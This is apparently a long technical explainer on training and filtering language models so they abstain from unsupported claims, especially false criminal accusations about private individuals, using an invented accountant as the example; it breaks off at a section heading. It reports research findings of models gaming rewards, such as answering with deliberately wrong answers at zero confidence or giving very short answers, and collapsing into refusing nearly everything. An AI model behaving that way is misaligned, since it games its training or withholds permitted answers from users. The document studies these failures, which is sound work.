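An early method, *R-Tuning* (2023), uses fine-tuning. The developer first has to find questions the model can't answer, which differ from one model to the next. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer samples several answers to each training question and compares them with the known right answer. If none is right, the developer sets "I don't know" as the target answer, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write it.

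The cutoff for "unknown" matters a lot. When Pan and colleagues used this procedure, they sampled 256 answers per question and counted a question as unknown only if all 256 were wrong, so a model that was right even once would still learn to answer. For damaging claims, a developer would want the target to be "I don't know" unless at least 254 of the 256 answers were right.

The main version of *R-Tuning* keeps the right answer as the target and adds a statement of how certain the model is, so that every known answer is still used in training. A model trained this way might make a hedged accusation against Corwin Tashbrook, the invented accountant, by giving its best guess about his record and then adding that it is unsure. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer with a refusal, which is much closer to what Tashbrook needs. In tests, models with 3 to 13 billion parameters trained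 on this variant refused unanswerable questions at an extremely high rate.

Changing a small share of the fine-tuning data can change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models abstained on more unanswerable questions when the answers were rewritten as refusals, and on fewer when they were rewritten as attempts to answer. They picked the examples by estimating how strongly each one affected abstention, which worked better than picking at random. One example that they estimated would discourage abstention was a fluent but general answer to a question about whether two obscure pieces of music were similar. Ordinary fine-tuning data could well contain many answers like that.

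Luo and colleagues cite earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning doesn't generalize well across subjects and that further fine-tuning can erode it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes such refusals as brittle because paraphrasing a question can change whether the model refuses. The training examples show the model what to write for particular questions, so it may learn to associate refusal with their wording or topic instead of with its own uncertainty. The training also doesn't penalize wrong answers to new questions.

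Results also depend on the model. Pan and colleagues compared five training methods on six sets of questions. They used a score that combines how many of the unanswerable questions a model declines with how many of its abstentions are warranted. *R-Tuning* came first or tied for first on three sets with Qwen3-8B, but last on five with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Rewarding answers, silence and errors differently

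Reinforcement learning lets the model make mistakes during training and penalizes them. Many of the recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with a ternary reward, which has one value each for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight.
2. A program or a second model compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it right, wrong or an abstention.
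3. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each reply. The difference is the reply's advantage.
5. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four of the eight replies are right, two are abstentions and two are wrong. The table shows the advantage of each kind of reply, first under the binary reward that developers commonly use, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

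| Reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ternary, λ = 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Ternary, λ = 9 | +2.75 | +1.75 | −7.25 |
| Ternary, λ = 99 | +25.25 | +24.25 | −74.75 |

The binary reward discourages abstention as much as error, so a model trained on it learns to guess. With λ = 1, abstention scores better than an error but still below average, because the model is right in four of its six attempts, which is above the threshold of 0.5. With λ = 9, the threshold rises to 0.9, so training encourages abstention on this question. With λ = 99, abstention has almost the same advantage as a right answer.

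*TruthRL* (2025) uses this reward with λ fixed at 1. Abstention rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model didn't simply learn to refuse. But Pan and colleagues show that the reward sets the threshold at 0.5 for every question, so a model that followed it perfectly would accuse Tashbrook at 51% confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that the experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, which varied the credit for abstaining, reached a threshold of at most 0.65.

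### What happened as the penalty rose

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with penalties from 0 to 10 on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| λ in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
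| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. The first increase nearly halved wrong answers while losing less than one percentage point of right answers. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers but lost 19 points of right answers.

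Mohamadi and colleagues also tested whether the model trained without a penalty could solve the problems that the penalized models usually declined. It solved about a third of those declined by the λ = 1 model and three quarters of those declined by the λ = 10 model. The λ = 10 model was still correct to decline under its reward, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence.

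None of these models would be safe enough for accusations. At λ = 99, even the most cautious one would average 0.6285 − 99 × 0.0275, or about −2.1 points per question, so it would do better to abstain every time. About 15% of its errors were only differences in notation, such as two ways of writing the same fraction, but its score would still be negative if those were counted as right.

The method was even more effective on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut the wrong answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, from around 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, training nearly failed. After about 80 steps, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

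Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, and a single answer about a person may contain claims that need different penalties. So Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on MATH with randomly varied penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased this model's abstention by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the random penalties, did slightly better. The model trained with random penalties had apparently learned mostly to respond to their average.

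This could be a serious problem for damaging claims. If 90% of the training questions were about ordinary facts with λ = 1 and 10% were about crimes with λ = 99, the average penalty would be 10.8, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 92%. A model that learned only the average would withhold birthplaces it was 90% sure of and state convictions it was 93% sure of. A model may respond more easily to the subject of a question than to a number in the prompt, but Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test that.

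### Adjusting the reward for silence

A fixed reward for abstention is the same however hard a question is for the model. Pan and colleagues try to correct this with TIAR, which uses the group of replies to measure difficulty. If p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right, TIAR adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention in the group. Abstentions therefore gain about 0.33 when two of six attempts are right and lose about 0.67 when five of six are right.

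Adjusting only the advantage of abstentions leaves the group average unchanged. Changing the reward itself would be simpler, but it would also change that average. On hard questions, this lowers the advantage of the few right answers, which are the most important for the model to learn from. When Pan and colleagues tried changing the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

TIAR's benefit was small. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, in a single training run. TIAR is also a poor fit for accusations, because its adjustment changes sign at 50% accuracy. If the model's answers about a conviction were right 70% of the time, TIAR would push it harder towards answering. A developer could move the threshold to 99%, but eight replies are too few to show whether a model meets it, since a model with 90% accuracy gets all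 eight right 43% of the time.

Liang and colleagues penalized needless abstention when training Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters. Some of the training questions have no answer, such as a math problem that never defines one of its variables. On these, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know", or 1 if it also correctly explains what is missing. On answerable questions, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

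| Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 1 for needless abstention | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions clearly reduced over-refusal. But this reward has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing is better than abstaining on any question that has an answer. If the model has no idea what the answer might be, guessing earns nothing, and abstaining with a good explanation earns u − (1 − u) on average, where u is the model's probability that the question has no answer. It should therefore guess unless the question is probably unanswerable. Tashbrook has no conviction, so the question of what he was convicted of has no answer. But if the model took the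 client's question as a sign that he probably had one, this reward would encourage it to name a crime.

### Rewarding honest confidence

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, leaves the decision to abstain until after training. The model gives an answer and a confidence figure, q, between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), use a reward that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out as follows, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

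reward = a − (q − a)²

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. A wrong answer given with zero confidence (q = 0) earns 0. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when it reports a confidence of q = p, and that reward is p². The model therefore earns more both by reporting its confidence accurately and by being right more often.

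The exact penalty formula makes a big difference. Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards accurate confidence but has no upper limit. On a toy task, the model learned to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it was right 34% of the time and still well calibrated.

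Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR model with their own on MATH. The RLCR model answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold for each penalty λ. At λ = 1 the results were close. At λ = 10 both approaches reduced wrong answers to just under 3%, but the RLCR model abstained on 55% of problems, compared with 34% for the model trained for that penalty. For many of the problems the RLCR model had answered correctly, its stated confidence was below the threshold of 0.91.

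Even so, RLCR has an advantage for claims about people because one model can serve every threshold. Ordinary software could require 50% confidence for a claim about Tashbrook's university and 99% for a claim about a conviction. This avoids having a model that learns only the average penalty.

This training is weakest at high confidence levels. Misreporting confidence reduces the expected reward by (q − p)², so a model that is right 98% of the time but reports 99.5% loses only about 0.0002 points per answer, which gives it almost no incentive to correct the error. Yet at λ = 99, making claims based on the inflated figure loses an average of about 1 point per claim compared with abstaining. A developer would probably need to correct the highest confidence figures separately, using claims with known answers.

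### Collapse into constant abstention

The failure at λ = 20 on logic puzzles has a fairly simple explanation. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied training in which one reply, such as "I don't know", earns a guaranteed reward and the alternative earns an uncertain one.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before training, about 70% of its answers were right, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward when the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Below this break-even penalty, the model kept answering nearly everything. In both training runs at four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

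When λ is just above break-even, the outcome depends on whether the model becomes accurate enough for answering to be worthwhile before it stops answering. With λ = 2.9, an answer has to be right 75% of the time to be worthwhile, so at first the model lost points by answering. But its accuracy on the mathematics problems passed 75% within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of them at the end. With λ = 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy. It stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, when its accuracy had reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other.

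Recovery is then very unlikely, because if all eight replies to a question are "I don't know", they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse mathematically. Developers often add a term to the training objective to keep the model close to its starting version, but the paper finds that this can fail to prevent the collapse.

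The model stops solving problems it could always solve before, probably because "I don't know" is the same sentence whatever the question, so making it more likely for a hard problem also makes it more likely for an easy one. A model can learn to tell the two apart, as the λ = 10 model did on logic puzzles, but it has to do so before it stops answering.

The experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues fit this account reasonably well. The table compares each penalty with the task's break-even penalty. For their models, the table uses the accuracy of the version trained without a penalty, so the ratios are rough.

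| Task | Accuracy | Break-even λ | λ in training | Ratio | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 70% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.25 | 6% |
| MATH | 88% | 7.7 | 10 | 1.3 | 34% |
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 | About a third |
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 20 | 3.8 | All |
| School mathematics | 70% | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4 | 99% or more |
| Medical exams | 50% | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 93% |
| Medical exams | 50% | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | Over 99% |

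Near-total abstention can be the right policy. The medical model had no group of questions on which it could reach 91% accuracy, so it was right to abstain at λ = 10. The school mathematics model, however, could solve some problems every time, and abstaining on those lost correct answers.

### Why λ = 99 is hard to train directly

A penalty of 99 is 42 times break-even for a model that is right 70% of the time, and about five times break-even for one that is right 95% of the time. The logic-puzzle model recovered at twice break-even. For a penalty of 99 to be twice break-even, a model would have to be about 98% accurate before the penalty was applied. These are small models on very different tasks, so these figures are only rough guides. Still, a developer who started training at λ = 99 on questions about people's criminal records should expect a model that never reports a conviction, even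 in well-documented cases.

A high penalty also requires a very accurate grader. Suppose a model is always right, but the grader mistakenly marks 1% of its answers as wrong. At λ = 99, its average reward is 0.99 − 0.01 × 99, which is exactly 0, so even a perfect model would gain nothing by answering. In the MATH experiment, notation differences affected 0.4% of the λ = 10 model's replies. At λ = 99, they would lower the average reward by about 0.4 points per question. Pan and colleagues used a language model as their judge and cite a validation in which it agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, which is far too low for a penalty this large.

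Standard GRPO can also cancel the penalty, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Bottman and Oblomkov note that this moves the break-even point. Suppose seven replies are abstentions and one is an answer. After the division, the answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1 or 99, so the effective threshold for that group is back at 0.5. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division, as did Mohamadi and colleagues. A developer who kept it might avoid collapse but get a model that accuses people at a much lower confidence than intended.

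### Raising the penalty in stages

A developer might avoid collapse by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a rule for when to raise it. Applied to abstention, their rule is that the developer should move to a higher penalty only when the share of the model's answers that are right exceeds the new threshold. For example, training might begin at λ = 1, move to λ = 9 when more than 90% of answers are right, and move to λ = 99 when more than 99% are.

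They tested this idea on a logic task in Datalog, a simple programming language, but not on abstention. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. It got a guaranteed reward if it claimed, without proof, that the conclusion followed. If it tried to show that the conclusion didn't follow, it got a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the demonstration. On the harder version of the task, models trained from the start with a low reward for a valid demonstration soon gave the honest answer on only 4% to 15% of the problems where the conclusion didn't follow. Models that first trained under more generous terms never fell below 67% in three runs.

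Other researchers have tried staged or adaptive rewards for abstention. KARL, which Bottman and Oblomkov describe, separates exploration from the training that calibrates abstention, because its developers found that under a fixed ternary reward, models that abstained too often early in training kept doing so. Another method, AWA-RL, adjusts the reward for abstention as training proceeds.

A staged penalty may not work as well for facts about people. In the Datalog runs that started slightly below break-even and recovered, the share of valid demonstrations rose by 12 percentage points. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of those points to better demonstrations and only about 1 to the model dropping problems it would have failed. A model can get better at logic with practice, but it can't learn whether Tashbrook has a record by practicing on other people's records. On questions like that,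 its accuracy can rise only if it gets better at choosing when to answer.

The medical experiment suggests that this is possible, but that the model may then answer few questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short medical exam questions that mostly test recall. As the penalty rose from 0 to 5, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 50% to 87%, but at a penalty of 5 it answered only 7% of the questions. A larger model would know more and answer more, though perhaps not about private individuals.

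### Does trained abstention carry over to accusations?

Mohamadi and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models on mathematics, logic, medicine or general questions. None of them penalized damaging claims separately, so an invented crime would be scored like any other wrong answer. Whether this training would protect someone like Tashbrook therefore depends on how well it transfers to damaging claims about real people.

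Some evidence suggests that abstention training carries over to unfamiliar questions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested their medical models on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient and are about ten times as long as those used in training. The model trained with λ = 5 answered 6% of these questions, and 86% of its answers were right, almost the same as on the familiar format. Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than its base model on two question sets it had not seen in training, 91% compared with 82% on one and 40% compared with 30% on the other.

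These are modest changes of subject, however. MedMCQA and MedQA are both multiple-choice medical exams. Careful reading is enough to notice the missing variable in one of Abstain-R1's math problems, but not to discover that Tashbrook was never convicted. Luo and colleagues found that the effects of their rewritten answers were concentrated on behavior related to abstention. That is good for the model's other abilities, but it also suggests that this kind of training changes fairly specific habits.

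The way models abstain on puzzles is another reason for doubt. Mohamadi and colleagues found that 59% of the 44 abstentions they examined referred to effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". A model can learn to give up when its reasoning becomes long and tangled, but it can invent a conviction, including the charge, court and sentence, as fluently as it gives a true answer. If difficulty is the model's signal to abstain, that signal may be absent when it makes a false accusation.

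A prompt's wording can affect whether a model abstains as much as its subject does. The model that Moon fine-tuned to follow stated thresholds largely stopped abstaining when the prompt asked for a short reply. Training a model to abstain on accusations would have to vary the phrasing, the language and the pressure from the user, or the model might abstain only when a question resembles the training examples.

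The safest course is probably to train on damaging claims directly. The questions would have to cover people with criminal convictions as well as people without any. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model to find bugs using only programs that had them, within 30 steps it called every correct program in the test faulty, although it had recognized 80% of them before. A model trained only on questions about innocent people could similarly learn to say "I have no reliable information" about everyone.

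A developer could also supply documents with each question, such as a court judgment against the man the client asked about, a judgment against someone else with the same name, or nothing relevant. The developer would then reward the model for reporting a conviction only when the documents supported it. A model can get better with practice at checking a name, a date and an occupation against a judgment, so its accuracy would be much more likely to rise before it stopped answering.

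## How can a long answer omit one claim and keep the rest?

Most requests about Corwin Tashbrook, the invented accountant, won't mention crime. A client may ask for a short biography, and the model may add a conviction halfway through. Refusing to write the biography would protect Tashbrook, but the client would lose the rest of it. A more precise system would split the draft into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and decide separately whether to keep each one.

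Suppose the model drafts this: "Corwin Tashbrook is an accountant who studied in Leeds. He founded his own firm in 2009. In 2016 a court convicted him of embezzling from a client, and he resigned as treasurer of a local charity as a result." Tashbrook has no criminal record, so the last sentence is false, but the system cannot yet detect this.

### From a draft to five decisions

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model drafts an answer, splits it into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. The model then replaces the doubtful claims with vaguer ones and rewrites the result as fluent text. To handle damaging claims, the pipeline would also have to identify whom each claim is about and rate how much harm the claim would do if it were false.

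When the draft is split into claims, each one has to make sense alone. In the draft, "as a result" refers to the conviction, so the full claim is that Tashbrook resigned because a court had convicted him. That claim can't be more probable than the conviction, and it is just as damaging. A claim's subject can also be someone other than the person the user asked about. If the draft said that Tashbrook's business partner went to prison, the partner would be the subject of that claim.

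The table uses an error penalty (λ) of 1 for harmless claims and 99 for serious accusations, with no cost for silence.

| Claim | Confidence | λ | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is an accountant | 98% | 1 | 50% | Keep |
| He studied in Leeds | 80% | 1 | 50% | Keep |
| He founded his own firm in 2009 | 45% | 1 | 50% | Soften to "He runs his own firm" (90%) |
| A court convicted him of embezzlement in 2016 | 93% | 99 | 99% | Check, and delete unless confirmed |
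| He resigned as a charity's treasurer because of the conviction | 85% | 99 | 99% | Soften to "He has been treasurer of a charity" (95%) |

The two claims that meet their thresholds have an expected score of 1.56. The softened claims add 1.70, if a vaguer claim scores as much as a precise one. Stating the conviction would lose 6 points on average, more than all the harmless claims together could earn.

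Softening is a good choice for harmless details. Goren and colleagues compared it with deleting doubtful claims across five models. On biographies, softening lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve by about 21% on average relative to deletion, which means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

Softening an accusation to avoid harm can instead cause it. Their method picks the most specific version of a claim that clears the confidence threshold. Suppose the model is 93% sure that a court convicted Tashbrook of embezzlement, 97% sure that he was involved in a criminal case, and 99.5% sure that he has had some contact with the courts. At a threshold of 99%, the method would choose the last version. That version might be true only because he once served on a jury, but it would sound terrible in a biography. Each softened version therefore needs its own damage rating.

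Goren and colleagues' measure of information also favors keeping accusations. It scores a claim higher the fewer people the claim fits, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Few people have been convicted of embezzlement, so deleting a claim about such a conviction would count as an unusually large loss of information. A developer who tuned a filter to retain information would have to exclude damaging claims from this measure.

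### Rating the damage

A filter could use a few levels of damage instead of an exact penalty for every claim. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Rating | Example | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | He studied in Leeds | 1 | 50% |
| Embarrassing | He failed his first accounting exam | 9 | 90% |
| Serious | A court convicted him of embezzlement | 99 | 99% |
| Grave | A court convicted him of murdering a child | 999 | 99.9% |

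The rating should describe the harm the claim would do if it were false, so the model or person who assigns it shouldn't see the confidence figure. They do need to see the surrounding text, because "He spent ten years in prison" could describe a chaplain's career. A list of forbidden words would flag a sentence about an expert who wrote a book on embezzlement, but miss one saying that somebody "helped himself to the client account".

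Rating a damaging claim as harmless is the more serious mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 damaging claims, a threshold of 99% let through 700 claims, about 3.5 of them false. Suppose the rating step wrongly rates a random 5% of the 1,000 as harmless. The threshold for those 50 is only 50%, so the system states all of them, and about 3.2 are false. The number of false damaging claims it states rises from 3.5 to 6.5, and the score falls from +350 to +65.

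Overrating the harm of a harmless claim does much less damage than missing an accusation. Deleting a fact like Tashbrook's time in Leeds, which the model holds with 80% confidence, loses 0.6 points. Missing an accusation loses about 5.7 points on average, so deleting up to nine such facts would be worthwhile to catch one more accusation.

### How conformal factuality sets a cutoff

A developer can also derive a cutoff from checked examples without choosing λ. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that aims for a chosen probability that every claim left in an answer is true. The method requires a confidence score for each claim and a set of answers whose claims people have checked.

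For each checked answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed every false claim. An answer without false claims needs a cutoff of 0. Suppose nine checked biographies need these cutoffs, in ascending order:

0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95

For an 80% guarantee, the developer takes the eighth figure, 0.85, as the cutoff and keeps only claims that score above it. If a new biography comes from the same source as the nine, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall into any of ten positions: below the first figure, between two neighboring figures, or above the last. In eight of the ten, that cutoff is 0.85 or lower, so every claim the developer keeps is true.

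With n checked answers and an acceptable error probability α, the developer takes the cutoff at position (n + 1)(1 − α) on the list, rounded up. The guarantee holds however bad the confidence score is, although a bad score leads to more deletions. The strictest guarantee possible is n/(n + 1), so a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 checked answers. With exactly 99, the developer must use the highest cutoff on the list, so one false claim with a very high confidence score can make the filter delete almost everything.

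Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 50 people, checking the claims by hand. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many of them included it. Filtering raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims.

An answer with every claim removed counts as correct, which makes strict guarantees look better than they are. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that filters set to high levels often produced empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had a relevant document to work from. They recommend reporting the share of answers that still contain at least one claim. Better scores can help filters keep more claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal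 prediction methods*, learned how to combine several scores, which raised the average share of claims retained on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a 90% level.

### Why rare accusations can escape the guarantee

The guarantee holds on average over all answers, and few biographies contain an accusation. Suppose 20 in 1,000 do. A 90% guarantee allows errors in 100 of the 1,000, so the accusations in all 20 could be false. Cherian and colleagues extend the method to other definitions of error, and a developer could use this to count only false accusations. Even then, a 1% limit would allow 10 biographies in 1,000 to contain a false accusation, which is half of those with any accusation. The developer therefore has to calibrate separately on biographies that contain accusations.

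Kotte's formula for the minimum rate of abstention shows the same problem. Suppose a model makes 9,800 ordinary claims, 5% of them false, and 200 accusations, 60% of them false. Overall, 6.1% of its claims are false. To reach a 5% target, a filter must delete at least (0.061 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.2%, of all claims. It could delete 116 false birthplaces and dates and leave all 120 false accusations in place. To reach a 1% target for the accusations alone, it must delete at least (0.60 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 60%, of them.

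Cherian and colleagues found such a gap in practice. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by how often readers viewed those pages. Under the standard method, the filter was substantially less likely to meet the target for people whom the training data probably covered less. When the researchers let the cutoff depend on the group, the filter met the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people.

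The main experiments on biographies allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the scores were so weak that a stricter standard would have left little text. Three false dates may be acceptable, but a biography with three invented convictions would also pass.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which studies predictions about Alzheimer's disease, finds that a shared cutoff fails groups with unusually large errors, while a separate cutoff fails groups with too few cases to calibrate it. Accusations probably have both problems. In the biography data, people with fewer than 100 page views a month made up 1.5% of the sample, or about 88 of the 5,890 biographies used to set the cutoffs. That is too few for a separate 99% guarantee, and perhaps only some of the 88 contain an accusation. More calibration data also helped in Kotte's tests, where the best of three methods could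 certify 11% of the combinations of model, task and target with 60% of each dataset available for calibration, but 4% with 10% available.

A cutoff also has to match the model that writes the text. When Chen, Chen and colleagues set cutoffs using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller models, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. Including similar falsehoods in the calibration data restored accuracy, but many more answers were empty. A false claim that an accountant was convicted of embezzlement is also very plausible, so a developer should expect the same trade-off.

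### Checking the page, the person and the quotation

A system that searches can check a claim against a document instead of relying on its own confidence. It can do this with an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested small entailment models on biographies and found that they did as well as or better than much larger language models that rated each claim. One strict version rejects a claim if any sentence in the source contradicts it. This suits accusations, because a news report may describe a charge in its first paragraph and an acquittal in its last.

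However, these tests assumed that the system had already found the right page. For Tashbrook, the hardest part is often determining whether the page is about him. Suppose a search finds a genuine judgment against a Corwin Tashbrook, and the system initially gives a 60% chance that the defendant is the accountant, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The judgment describes the defendant as an accountant in Leeds. If only 1 in 50 other men with the name would fit that description, the odds rise to 75 to 1, or 98.7%, which is still below the 99% threshold. If the birth year also matches, and 1 in 40 others would share it, the odds rise to 3,000 to 1, or about 99.97%. A birth year that doesn't match should rule the judgment out unless one of the records is wrong.

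The calculation works only if the details are independent. A town and a local employer, for example, shouldn't count as two separate matches. The details about the accountant must also come from a source other than the judgment, or the system will be comparing the judgment with itself.

Quotations are easier to check, because software can search a source for the exact words. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh argues that a company might be negligent if it doesn't check whether the quotations its model produces exist in the training data. If checking isn't feasible, he suggests that the model stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, because they signal that the words are real. Dropping the quotation marks would make a false accusation somewhat less convincing but wouldn't remove it. A genuine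 quotation can also mislead if the model attributes it to the wrong person or cuts it short.

Volokh also proposes that a program automatically recheck its output when the text seems to allege misconduct. When he asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors with criminal convictions, it falsely said that one real professor had faced plagiarism allegations. It withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail, so an automatic second question might have caught the error before he saw it. As with the Aachen answer, the recheck should look for evidence, not just ask the model to confirm the claim.

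Sources can be wrong too. If a court convicted someone in 2016 and an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2018, a news report from 2016 still supports the claim that the person has a conviction. A careful system would search for later rulings and corrections before repeating an old ruling. If ten websites copied the same story, it should count them as one source. A page that a chatbot wrote may contain the falsehood the system is trying to check, so for convictions it is safer to require the court's own record.

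### What a deletion can leave behind

A filter can leave only true sentences and still mislead the reader. Suppose prosecutors charged Maud Ellerslade, the invented minister, with taking bribes, and a court acquitted her. The model assigns 99% confidence to the charge and 95% to the acquittal. A filter with a single cutoff of 97% keeps the charge and deletes the acquittal. Nothing in the result is false, so it counts as a success under conformal factuality. To prevent this, the system has to link the two claims and state the charge only if it also gives the outcome.

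Deletion can also leave an insinuation. If the filter removes Tashbrook's conviction but keeps "he resigned as a charity's treasurer in 2016", a client may wonder why he left. A note that the system has removed a claim about his criminal history would be even worse. The softened version in the table avoids this by leaving out the resignation.

Sometimes the harm comes from putting two true statements together. "Tashbrook kept the charity's accounts until 2016. That year, someone embezzled £40,000 from the charity." Each sentence could pass every check on its own, but most readers would still conclude that Tashbrook took the money.

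In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, deleting claims hid that several people shared a name. GPT-4 had listed four people called John Estes, and the filtered answer described only a blues guitarist. If the question were about misconduct, a user might attribute a conviction to the only person still in the answer.

One possible safeguard is a second model that reads only the finished text and lists any misconduct a reader would infer. The system could treat each inference as a new claim, with its own damage rating and threshold. Goren and colleagues found that rewriting the selected claims as fluent text mostly preserved their content, but a faithful rewrite also preserves any insinuation.

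### Training a model to leave claims out

Training can teach a model to omit doubtful claims while it writes. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a binary reward. A second model compares the whole answer with web pages, and the answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts those pages and 0 otherwise.

Qwen3-8B, an open model, learned to drop mostly false claims from biographies. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. About 5 of the 13.6 remaining claims were still wrong. The result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When that penalty was too weak, the model earned its reward by giving very short answers.

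The reward penalizes only contradictions, which leaves a serious gap for accusations against private people. Probably no web page says that Tashbrook was never convicted of embezzlement, so an invented conviction would earn the full reward. The researchers also left out prompts with fewer than three web pages found, so the training probably included few people as obscure as he is. For damaging claims, the reward should require a supporting source and treat the absence of one as a failure.

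Scoring each claim separately would let a developer penalize some claims more than others. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits answers into atomic claims and rewards answers for being truthful and for covering a checklist of correct facts. The checklist counteracts the tendency to say too little. A developer could add a much larger penalty for unsupported accusations, and put well-documented convictions on the checklist so that the model still reports them.

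*GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for extracting the right evidence as well as for giving the right answer. That is close to what training on accusations requires, but the reward measures how closely the extracted words match a reference text. Judgments against two men with the same name could score very similarly, so the reward would also need to check that the evidence is about the right man.

Training a model to hedge each claim is less suitable. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models to attach a phrase matching their confidence to each assertion, deliberately without changing what they assert. This is useful for a birthplace, but in the Tashbrook example the answer would still contain the accusation, accurately hedged.

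### A filter outside the model or a trained habit

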